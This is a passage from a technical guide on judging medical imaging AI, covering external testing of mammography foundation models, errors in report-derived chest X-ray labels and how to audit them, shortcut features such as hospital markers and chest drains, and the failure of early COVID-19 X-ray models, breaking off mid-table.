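Nguyen and colleagues ran a more direct test on mammograms. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 15 foundation models, using images from one collection, and tested it on others. MaMA, whose only reported source of mammograms is EMBED, had the best average external AUC for breast density (0.865) and for cancer (0.718). Mammo-FM, which was also trained on two private collections, scored 0.846 and 0.714. VersaMammo, which had three public sources, scored only 0.581 for cancer.

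These models differ in much besides their data, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of a narrow source. DINOv3, a general model with no special training in mammography, allows a cleaner comparison. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it further on EMBED alone, its external AUC rose slightly for density, from 0.848 to 0.853, but fell for cancer, from 0.677 to 0.626. MaMA's lead also calls for some caution because EMBED was one of the external cancer sets, and MaMA's AUC of 0.718 is modest for the best of 15 models.

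The number of hospitals that supplied a model's training images is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will stay accurate at a new hospital. A model trained on images from one hospital that has done well in tests on patients like the buyer's is a better choice than a model trained on images from twenty hospitals but never tested on such patients.

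## Checking how the labels were made

A test on suitable patients can still mislead if the labels are wrong. The reference standard is the source that researchers treat as the truth when they score a model, and errors in it are called label noise. In the NIH collection, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, nearly all the labels were taken from radiologists' written reports, mostly by software, without anyone looking at the images again.

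### How software turns a report into a label

*German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023) describes a German version of the program that produced CheXpert's labels. The program first searches the report for phrases from a list for each finding. The list for pneumothorax includes "pneumothorax" and "pleural dehiscence". It then checks the words within a set distance of each phrase. A negation such as "can be excluded" makes the mention negative, a word such as "unlikely" makes it uncertain, and otherwise the mention is positive. Last, it combines the mentions of each finding. One positive mention makes the finding positive for the whole report, and if there is none, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. If no disease is positive or uncertain, the report gets the label "no finding".

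A radiology report might read, "Small pleural effusion. Pneumothorax can be excluded. Pneumonia unlikely." The program would label effusion positive, pneumothorax negative and pneumonia uncertain. Most classifiers need a yes or a no, so researchers must decide how to count "uncertain". Wollek and colleagues count it as positive, which turns "pneumonia unlikely" into a case of pneumonia. They count findings that the radiologist didn't mention, such as an enlarged heart in this example, as negative.

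Negation can cause labeling errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows an example from MIMIC-CXR in which an X-ray is labeled with pneumonia even though its report concludes there is no sign of it. Radiologists can also rule out a finding without using a negative word, for example by writing that the heart is of normal size. The German program's F1 score for detecting negation was 0.98 for pneumothorax but only 0.63 for an enlarged heart. Detecting uncertainty was harder still, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.73 for most findings.

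The other two problems would remain even with perfect software. Radiologists write to answer another doctor's question, so they may leave out an enlarged heart that everyone already knows about. They also use information that isn't in the image, such as a fever or an earlier scan. A hazy area on an X-ray can be infection, fluid or blood, and the patient's history often decides which of these the radiologist writes down.

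Labels can even depend on which section of a report they come from. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists separately labeled two sections of the same MIMIC-CXR reports: the findings section, which describes the image, and the impression section, which sums up the diagnosis. The study measured agreement between the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The average kappa across four common chest X-ray findings was 0.31.

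### Panels, biopsies and follow-up

Having a panel of radiologists reread the images avoids the gaps in reports, but the radiologists often disagree. Fytas and colleagues asked two consultants to label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and to label the reports without seeing the X-rays. On the images, their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and only 0.15 for atelectasis. On the reports, it was between 0.80 and 0.94.

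High agreement between people reading the same radiology reports makes labels taken from those reports look more reliable than they are. Two people can easily agree on what a radiologist wrote, even if the radiologist was wrong. For consolidation (airspace filled with fluid or other material), kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.94 between the two readers of the reports but about 0.22 between the reports and the images.

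Larger panels don't remove the disagreement either. Five radiologists independently read the 500 X-rays in CheXpert's test set. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five saw atelectasis in 32 X-rays and none saw it in 200, so they disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the set.

It also matters what the panel could see. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three of 17 chest radiologists checked each X-ray study without seeing one another's answers or the original report. However, they did see labels that a language model had extracted from the report, and were asked to agree or disagree with them. People tend to favour an answer that has been suggested to them, so agreement between these radiologists is weaker evidence than agreement between readers who saw no suggested answers.

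A biopsy shows whether tissue is cancerous, but doctors take one only when something already looks suspicious. For other patients, researchers can use follow-up, for example by counting a screening mammogram as cancer-free if no cancer is diagnosed in the next year or two. Both methods will count some cancers that no reader could have seen on the image, which lowers a model's measured sensitivity. They are still the right way to test a product sold to find cancer. A biopsy is little help for a finding defined by its appearance, such as consolidation, so a blinded panel is better for those. Pneumonia is harder to label because the diagnosis depends partly on symptoms, which a panel can't learn from the images alone.

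### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the labels have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

| | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly diseased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A perfect model flags exactly the 100 diseased patients. Scored against these labels, it appears to find only 80 of 125 cases, a sensitivity of 0.64. Its apparent specificity is 855 of 875, or 0.977. Its AUC would be about 0.81, even though it ranks every diseased patient above every healthy one.

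Most of the error in the perfect model's measured performance comes from the 45 healthy patients labelled as having the disease. Such labels lower the model's apparent sensitivity more when the disease is rare. With the same label quality, its apparent sensitivity would be 0.94 if half the patients were ill and 0.14 if 1% were.

So far the errors have been random, meaning that nothing in the image predicts which labels are wrong, so a model can't learn to reproduce them. Labels of this quality mark about 80% of diseased images and 5% of healthy ones as diseased. A model trained on them can at best give diseased images a score near 0.80 and healthy ones a score near 0.05. These scores are no longer true probabilities of disease, but they still rank diseased images above healthy ones. With few training images, random errors do reduce real accuracy somewhat, because the network may memorise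 them.

Labeling errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the 20 missed patients all have mild disease, and the 45 false cases all have an old scar that the software mistook for disease. A network can learn both patterns, so that it misses mild disease and flags scars. Its true sensitivity and specificity are then 0.80 and 0.95, but against test labels with the same faults it scores 1.00 on both, far above what a perfect model would score on those labels. An internal test can't reveal this. An external test may not either if its labels were made the same way. For example, the same program labeled both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

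Real labels contain both kinds of error. MURA is a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) compared these labels with a radiologist's re-reading. The "abnormal" label was present for 92% of X-rays with a fracture, 85% of those with metal hardware and only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. A network trained on the labels had an AUC of 0.98 for hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Degenerative changes are also subtler than a metal plate, so label errors don't explain the whole difference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant, which would produce a similar pattern wherever labels come from clinical practice.

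It is hard to measure how much label noise reduces a model's performance in practice. Wollek and colleagues trained one network on 4,507 chest X-rays from Munich with manual pneumothorax labels and another on the same X-rays with mined labels. On 1,267 manually labelled test images, the AUC was 0.934 with manual labels and 0.858 with mined labels. A model trained on NIH data reached 0.728, but its training data also came from a different hospital, with different patients and equipment, so that gap is weak evidence about the effect of labels.

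Wollek and colleagues suggest that noisier labels explain the first gap. I̶t̶ is difficult to see how.

The mined labels had a sensitivity of 0.997 and a specificity of 0.991 against the manual ones, so about 34 of the 4,507 were wrong. Random errors at that rate should do little harm. Some of the gap in AUC may be due to chance. The paper gives one AUC for each set of labels, and its confidence intervals come from resampling the test images, so they don't include variation between training runs.

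### Audits of public labels

In 2019 a radiologist reviewed around 700 images from the NIH and MURA collections. For most NIH labels, the share that were correct was 10% to 30% lower than the collection's documentation claimed.

The labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR were no more reliable in a 2025 check. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows the share of labels that each radiologist agreed with.

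| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

With 20 images per label, an agreement of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 61%, so small differences in the table aren't meaningful. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Still, most of the label errors look real. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and in 64 of these the original report supported the radiologist, so the software had misread the report.

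Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, traced most missing labels to a different cause, reports that don't mention the finding. Their radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies, but the public labels marked only 14 of these. The report didn't mention an enlarged heart in 1,011 of the 1,066 missed cases and denied one in the other 55.

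The two audits are consistent with each other because they checked different kinds of labels. Five sixths of Rafferty and Rajan's images carried a disease label, which is the label a misread negation produces. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues checked 2,160 studies, of which 1,998 were labelled "no finding", so their sample was suited to catching omissions. Of the 16 studies with a public label of enlarged heart, 14 were labelled correctly, in line with the high agreement in the table.

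The figure of 14 in 1,080 also can't be generalized to MIMIC-CXR as a whole, because the researchers selected the studies so that half showed an enlarged heart, and very few of the reports mentioned any abnormality. Their radiologists saw the reports too, so the re-reading was not blinded.

Across 12 findings in the Cambridge X-rays, 59% of the positives on the images (469 of 794) counted as negative in the reports, and 40% of the positives in the reports (245 of 618) were negative on the images. Fytas and colleagues scored a range of models against both sets of labels. For consolidation, the mean AUC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels, even though most of the models had learned from reports. A similar effect may partly explain why the two NIH-trained networks scored higher on Hanoi's panel labels than on NIH data.

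The choice of labels can also change which model ranks first. Fytas and colleagues ranked models that were pretrained on images paired with report text and then fine-tuned, once by image labels and once by report labels. For atelectasis, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### One word, several definitions

Some disagreements are about what a word means. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used the language model GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The new labels matched the old ones 96.4% of the time, but for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) they matched only 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Some of the old positive labels came from reports that mentioned only small nodes,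 which are usually harmless. Radiologists checked 99 of the disputed lymphadenopathy labels against the reports and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 91. Relabeling reports more accurately can fix errors like these, but it can't add findings that the radiologist never wrote down.

Nguyen and colleagues, for example, had to combine mammography datasets that define "cancer" differently. For VinDr-Mammo, they counted an examination as cancer if radiologists had put it in category 5 of BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. Category 5 means a strong suspicion, but no biopsy has to confirm it, and a cancer that radiologists had placed in category 4 would not count. Other datasets sort images only into normal, benign and abnormal. A model's AUC can therefore differ between two such datasets even if the model is equally good at finding cancer in both.

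Renaming a label can also introduce errors. The CheXpert program has a class for "lung lesion" but none for lung cancer, so the poor agreement on lung cancer in Rafferty and Rajan's audit may come partly from giving a broad label a narrower name.

### How to audit a set of labels

An audit should start with the written definition of each label, including how uncertain and unmentioned findings were labeled. If the developer can't supply one, radiologists have nothing to check the labels against.

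The next step is to draw separate random samples of the images labelled positive and those labelled negative. A sample of about 100 images gives the share of correct labels to within 10 percentage points, and one of about 400 gives it to within 5. The negatives usually need the larger sample, because a small error in their estimated error rate can greatly change the estimated sensitivity of the labels. In the worked example, 20 of the 875 negative labels were wrong, or 2.3%, and the labels' sensitivity was 0.80. If the error rate were estimated at 1% instead, the estimated sensitivity would be about 0.90, and at 4% it would be about 0.70. Even if a sample of 100 negatives contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

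Hand-picked images can show that labelling errors exist, but not how common they are. For example, Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH images and found a chest drain in three that a program had labelled as having none. Checking only the cases where two sets of labels differ is an efficient way to find faulty definitions, but it doesn't give an error rate either.

At least two radiologists should then read each image at full clinical quality, without seeing the label, the report, the model's output or each other's answers. If the diagnosis depends on symptoms, they should get the clinical history. Someone else should label the reports without seeing the images. Comparing the image readings with the report labels shows whether the software misread the report, which better software can fix, or the original radiologist left the finding out, which only a new reading of the image can fix.

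An audit should report kappa alongside percentage agreement for each finding. In the audit of enlarged hearts, labels and radiologists agreed on 51% of studies, but kappa was only 0.01, meaning that they agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Kappa between the two readers is just as important, because if it is as low as the 0.15 for atelectasis in Cambridge, a mismatch with the public label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

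A senior radiologist can settle the disputed cases. Where none is available, Fytas and colleagues' results support counting a finding as present if either reader saw it. For atelectasis, this rule's agreement with the senior radiologist's decisions had a kappa of about 0.90, compared with 0.21 for a rule that required both readers to see it. A senior radiologist at another hospital might reject more of the disputed findings, so the rule is worth checking on a few dozen cases first.

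Disputed images should stay in the test set, because removing them leaves the easy ones and raises the model's score. The auditor can score the model twice, once with all the disputed images labeled diseased and once with all of them labeled healthy. If the model is good enough in only one of the two scorings, the labels are too uncertain to justify buying it.

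## Testing for shortcut features

A model can do well on suitable patients with correct labels and still rely on shortcut features. A shortcut feature is something visible in the image that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease, such as a hospital's marker or a tube inserted as treatment. Relying on shortcuts inflates a model's internal test results, and the model can lose accuracy at a hospital where the feature is missing or correlates with something else. There are several ways to test for shortcuts, but most give weaker evidence than they seem to.

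### Why training rewards any useful cue

Training software repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce a penalty called the loss. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the loss on one image is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Any pattern of pixels that helps to predict the label lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with lungs or disease, and a bright metal marker is often easier to learn than a faint shadow.

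Suppose a dataset has 8,388 X-rays from a hospital where 34.2% show pneumonia and 22,062 from one where 1.2% do. A network that predicts the overall rate, 10.3%, for every image has an average loss of 0.33. If it instead recognises the hospital and predicts that hospital's rate, its average loss falls by a third, to 0.22, even though it has learned nothing about what pneumonia looks like.

### Pneumonia at two hospitals

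In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and used X-rays from an Indiana University patient network for external testing. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

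The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training images. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined AUC can be higher than both because it also includes pairs in which the ill patient comes from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other.

A program that ignored the lungs and only sorted images by hospital would do well on such pairs. Applying each hospital's pneumonia rate to its test images gives roughly these numbers:

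| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |
| Total | 3,134 | 27,316 |

If the program gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one, it correctly ranks a pair of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH. Mount Sinai has 91.5% of the patients with pneumonia, and NIH has 79.8% of those without, so this happens in 0.915 × 0.798, or 73%, of pairs. The program ranks about 2% of pairs in the wrong order. In the other 25%, both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.73 + 0.25 ÷ 2, or about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

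The network's result also depended mostly on these mixed pairs. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ranked at least 97% of the pairs with an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. When both patients came from the same hospital, it ranked only 73% to 81% of pairs correctly.

Pooling the two hospitals' images doesn't seem to have made the network worse. It was about as accurate at each hospital as a network trained there alone, and its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the single-hospital networks. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, though, so the 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The clearest effect of pooling was to raise the internal score without a matching gain in the ability to recognise pneumonia.

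The model could easily have recognised the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do only that, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

Using the hospital to predict pneumonia can't fully explain the high combined score, however. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia, yet it scored 0.862 on the combined test. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker, since most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also more inclusive, because they counted pneumonia that the radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

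To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of patients, with 10,000 from each hospital per set. They kept the overall pneumonia rate in each set at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
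| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia. If the networks had scored Mount Sinai images higher only because the patients looked sicker, the internal AUC should have fallen when most of the pneumonia was at NIH. The networks must have learned from the training data which hospital had more of it. At Indiana, the AUC was lower for all four unbalanced sets, but with 39 cases the intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shortcut made the networks worse at a new hospital. Models trained on early COVID-19 collections had a more extreme form of this shortcut problem.

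### Splitting results by the suspected cue

The simplest test is to score the model separately on images with and without the suspected cue. For models trained on several hospitals, this means checking the AUC within each hospital, which would have shown immediately that the 0.931 was inflated.

The best-known use of this test concerns pneumothorax, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain to let the air out. A radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team reviewed the errors of a network trained on NIH X-rays and noticed that many missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the drains and found that the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared with 0.87 overall. When the network flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time among cases with drains and 60% among those without.

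Eighty percent of the positive test cases already had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflects performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, for whom a warning would help most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If the team had compared both groups of ill patients with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, which is 0.91. The paper doesn't specify which healthy images it used for each AUC, and this choice can greatly change the result.

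Anyone testing for a shortcut feature should label it in images without the disease as well as in images with it. Suppose a program detects chest drains and nothing else. Of 100 patients with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), 80 have a drain, and of 900 patients without a pneumothorax, 45 have a drain for some other reason. The program's overall AUC is (0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 2, or 0.875, although it can't recognise a pneumothorax. If we compare the pneumothorax cases with all 900 other patients, the AUC is 0.975 for cases with a drain and 0.475 for cases without. But if we compare patients with drains only with one another, and do the same for patients without drains, both AUCs are 0.5, which is no better than chance.

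A model can do worse on pneumothoraces that doctors chose not to drain even if it doesn't rely on a shortcut, because these may be small and hard to see, and their labels may be less reliable.

Newer models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports show a similar pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them zero-shot (without further training for the task). They compared each model's features for an X-ray with its features for the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", and took the closer phrase as the more likely answer. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for prevalence so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax cases had drains. According to the abstract, all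 six did better, but in the results CXR-CLIP was an exception. It had little accuracy to lose, since its AUC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, one of the same six models. They left MedCLIP's image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its features, using NIH labels. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

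This is weak reassurance, because the drain labels are unreliable. For patients without a pneumothorax, both studies used labels from a drain detector that Sourget and colleagues had trained only on images of patients with a pneumothorax. In Pedersen and colleagues' test set, the detector labeled 10,494 of the 22,931 images without a pneumothorax (46%) as showing a drain. That seems far too many, and it may well have mistaken other tubes and wires for drains. Pedersen and colleagues' inspection showed that it also missed some real drains. Such errors mix images with and without drains, which usually makes the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

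Better labels don't have to be expensive. Cheplygina and colleagues had two people without medical training study annotation guides and then label chest drains in about 3,500 NIH images. Their best drain detector trained on those labels had an AUC of about 0.90 to 0.93 when tested against a radiologist's labels. They still advise against using non-expert labels to claim that one diagnostic model is better than another.

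### A commercial model that passed

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, split the results of Annalise CXR, a commercial product that reports 124 findings on chest X-rays, by subgroup. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations, with access to earlier and later images and any CT reports. For simple pneumothorax, the kind that doesn't push the heart and windpipe to one side, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. The second figure correctly compares ill patients with healthy patients, none of whom had drains.

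Most of the authors worked for the vendor, though Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no competing interests. The result is good evidence that the product doesn't need a drain to detect a pneumothorax, but weaker evidence of how it would perform at a new hospital, because the test images came from the same population as the training images and only 65 cases of simple pneumothorax had no drain. Seah and colleagues report AUCs, so a buyer would still need to know the product's sensitivity for such cases at its threshold.

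Seah and colleagues credit the result to training labels that marked drains as a separate finding. As support, they point out that the largest fall in AUC, to 0.968, was in patients who weren't upright, the only subgroup without its own training label. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, and they didn't compare the model with a version trained without drain labels.

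Other developers have avoided the cue. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a drain and still reports AUCs above 0.94. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a network trained with outlines of the collapsed lung's edge.

### Finding cues nobody suspected

Splitting results works only for cues that someone has thought of. Reading a model's errors can suggest new ones, as it did with drains, but the reviewer also needs to check the cases the model got right. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, looked at ten poorly placed breathing tubes that a later version of the Annalise product failed to flag. All ten patients also had a feeding tube or an endoscope in the gullet. The product may do worse when a second device is present, but patients with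 breathing tubes commonly have feeding tubes too, so the count means little without the same figure for the tubes the product flagged correctly.

Software can help with the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped pneumothorax images by the features the network had computed from them, then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Chest drains were present in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. The same method did not clearly separate the known subgroups of bone X-rays in the MURA collection, so failing to find a clear difference between groups doesn't rule out a hidden cue.

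### Predicting the hospital from the image

A developer can also train a network to predict the hospital, scanner or department from the image alone. If it does no better than chance, the diagnostic model probably can't detect the source either. If it does better, the diagnostic model could use the source as a shortcut wherever the disease is also more common in some sources than in others.

In Zech and colleagues' images, the most obvious clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital's identity. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression may be spread over the whole image.

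A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so knowing the department could help a model predict it. The researchers found out why the departments were so easy to tell apart only when they inspected the images manually. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

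This test shows that the image contains the cue, or that a model's features encode it, meaning that another program can recover the cue from them. It doesn't show that the model uses the cue for its diagnosis. Suppose two models both compute a feature s for a shadow in the lung and a feature m for the hospital's marker. The first calculates its pneumonia score as 2s and the second as 2s + 3m. A program can identify the hospital from m in both models, but changing the marker alters only the second model's score.

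In the balanced set from Zech and colleagues' experiment, the images still came from the same two hospitals, but pneumonia prevalence was 5% at each, so knowing the hospital didn't help predict the label. The network scored almost the same on internal images and on images from Indiana.

Sourget and colleagues could predict patients' sex from the features of all six image-text models, with AUCs from 0.86 to 0.97 when they used a small neural network. They caution that this doesn't prove the models use sex as a shortcut. Plotting the features in two dimensions isn't much use for ruling out a shortcut either, because the sexes appeared thoroughly mixed in their plots even though the small network could tell them apart.

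Automated tests can also raise false alarms. In the preprint *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts in a model's features. They ran 12 of them on artificial data with no shortcut, and three reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms in that experiment. Anyone using such a tool should first run it on data known to be free of the suspected shortcut.

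### Masking the anatomy or the cue

If a model can still diagnose lung disease from an image with the lungs masked out, the rest of the image must contain useful information. *Mask of truth* (2024) tested this for five chest conditions, using images without the lungs and images with only the lungs. It did the same for glaucoma with the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues report that the networks performed well on the chest images even with the lungs masked out.

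The meaning of high accuracy with the lungs covered depends on the disease and on how the researchers trained the network. An enlarged heart, for example, remains visible, so high accuracy in detecting it is no cause for concern. A mask that closely follows the lungs also preserves their outline, which disease can change. *Mask of truth* therefore includes masks of increasing size, up to ones that cover the whole picture.

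Training a network on images with the lungs masked out can show that there is a cue outside the lungs, but a network trained on whole images might not use that cue. Testing the whole-image network on masked images is a more direct way to check. But a large black shape is unlike anything in its training data, so accuracy could fall because the image looks strange, not because the lungs are missing.

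Covering the suspected cue and leaving the anatomy visible can be more informative. If painting over a chest drain lowers the pneumothorax score much more than painting over a similar area elsewhere, the model probably uses the drain. The painted area has to look natural and must not hide the edge of the collapsed lung. This test needs only the model's scores, so a hospital could run it on a commercial product that accepts edited images.

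### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly networks encode a patient's age and measured whether this changed the networks' errors. They trained networks on NIH X-rays to detect pleural effusion, with a second output that predicted age from the same features. They scaled the training signal from the age output to make the network encode more information about age, or reversed the signal to make it encode less. They trained five networks at each of 25 scaling values, for a total of 125.

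They then froze each network's features and trained a simple program to predict age from them. A smaller error meant that the network encoded age more strongly. The error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for a program that always guessed the average age. They also measured how much each network's sensitivity and false alarm rate changed with the patient's age. If these rates change more in networks that encode age more strongly, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

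In the original data, patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than those without one. The correlation between age encoding and uneven errors was weak, at 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers removed images to widen the age difference to 11 years. When they matched the ages, they found no significant correlation.

The same experiment provides direct evidence that how well a network encodes age doesn't show whether it uses age to make its predictions. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on the age-matched data, and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

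They also applied the test to race. Among networks that detected an enlarged heart on CheXpert images, those that encoded race more strongly tended to have more uneven errors between Black and white patients (correlation 0.47). Some of the alternative networks had smaller differences between the groups and were just as accurate overall.

The evidence of a shortcut was weaker for acne. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, the network encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive in older patients. Yet the correlation between encoding and uneven errors was only 0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that something else probably caused most of the difference in sensitivity. For example, acne may look different in older people, or the training data may have included too few older patients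 with it. But 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so their result doesn't rule out a weak shortcut for acne.

Shortcut testing can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm it does. It requires a record of the attribute for each patient, and it works only if the scaling changes how strongly the networks encode that attribute. Brown and colleagues used it for age and race, so it is still unproven for hospital markers or chest drains. A hospital can't run the test on a product it has bought, because the test involves training many versions of the network. The hospital can ask whether the developer has run it, and can split its own results by any cue that its staff can see and label.

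## COVID-19 chest imaging models as a case of failure

In early 2020, laboratory tests for the coronavirus were in short supply, and researchers hoped to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans instead. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they built thousands of models that year. Many papers reported high accuracy, but when other researchers rebuilt such models and tested them on images from new hospitals, the models lost much of their accuracy because they had largely learned to tell one collection of images from another.

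### Patients from one source, controls from another

Few hospitals had published X-rays of the new disease, so developers took COVID-19 images from one place and controls (images of people without COVID-19) from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its COVID-19 images came from GitHub-COVID, an online collection of X-rays taken from websites and figures in scientific papers. The collection held 408 images, 312 labelled as COVID-19. The controls were the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection, which ends in 2015.

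A program that only recognised whether an image came from GitHub-COVID would have an almost perfect AUC of 0.9996 on this dataset. It would give a high score to all 312 COVID-19 images and to the other 96 images from the same source, and a low score to every NIH image.

The source of an image is also easy to recognise. Some of the GitHub-COVID images had arrows and other annotations that the NIH images lacked, and the left and right markers looked different. If the controls were X-rays of small children, a network could distinguish them from the COVID-19 cases by chest size.

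Controls can also be poorly chosen. Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, trained a model on 500 patients from two hospitals in Lombardy. At the second hospital, the controls were patients from the same weeks of 2019 whose reports mentioned no lung abnormality. None of them can have had COVID-19, so their labels were correct. But a network can separate them from COVID-19 patients by telling normal lungs from abnormal ones, and it may then flag any pneumonia as COVID-19. The type of X-ray also differed at that hospital, where 87 of the 115 COVID-19 patients had a bedside X-ray, compared with 16 of the 115 controls. Classifying those patients by X-ray type alone would give an AUC of 0.81.

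### What DeGrave and colleagues found

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. Its COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and its controls from PadChest, a collection from a single hospital. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from both. The table lists the AUCs and the share of X-rays taken from front to back, a common view for patients too ill to go to the X-ray room.

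| Training data | Front-to-back, COVID-19 source | Front-to-back, controls | Internal AUC | AUC on the other dataset |
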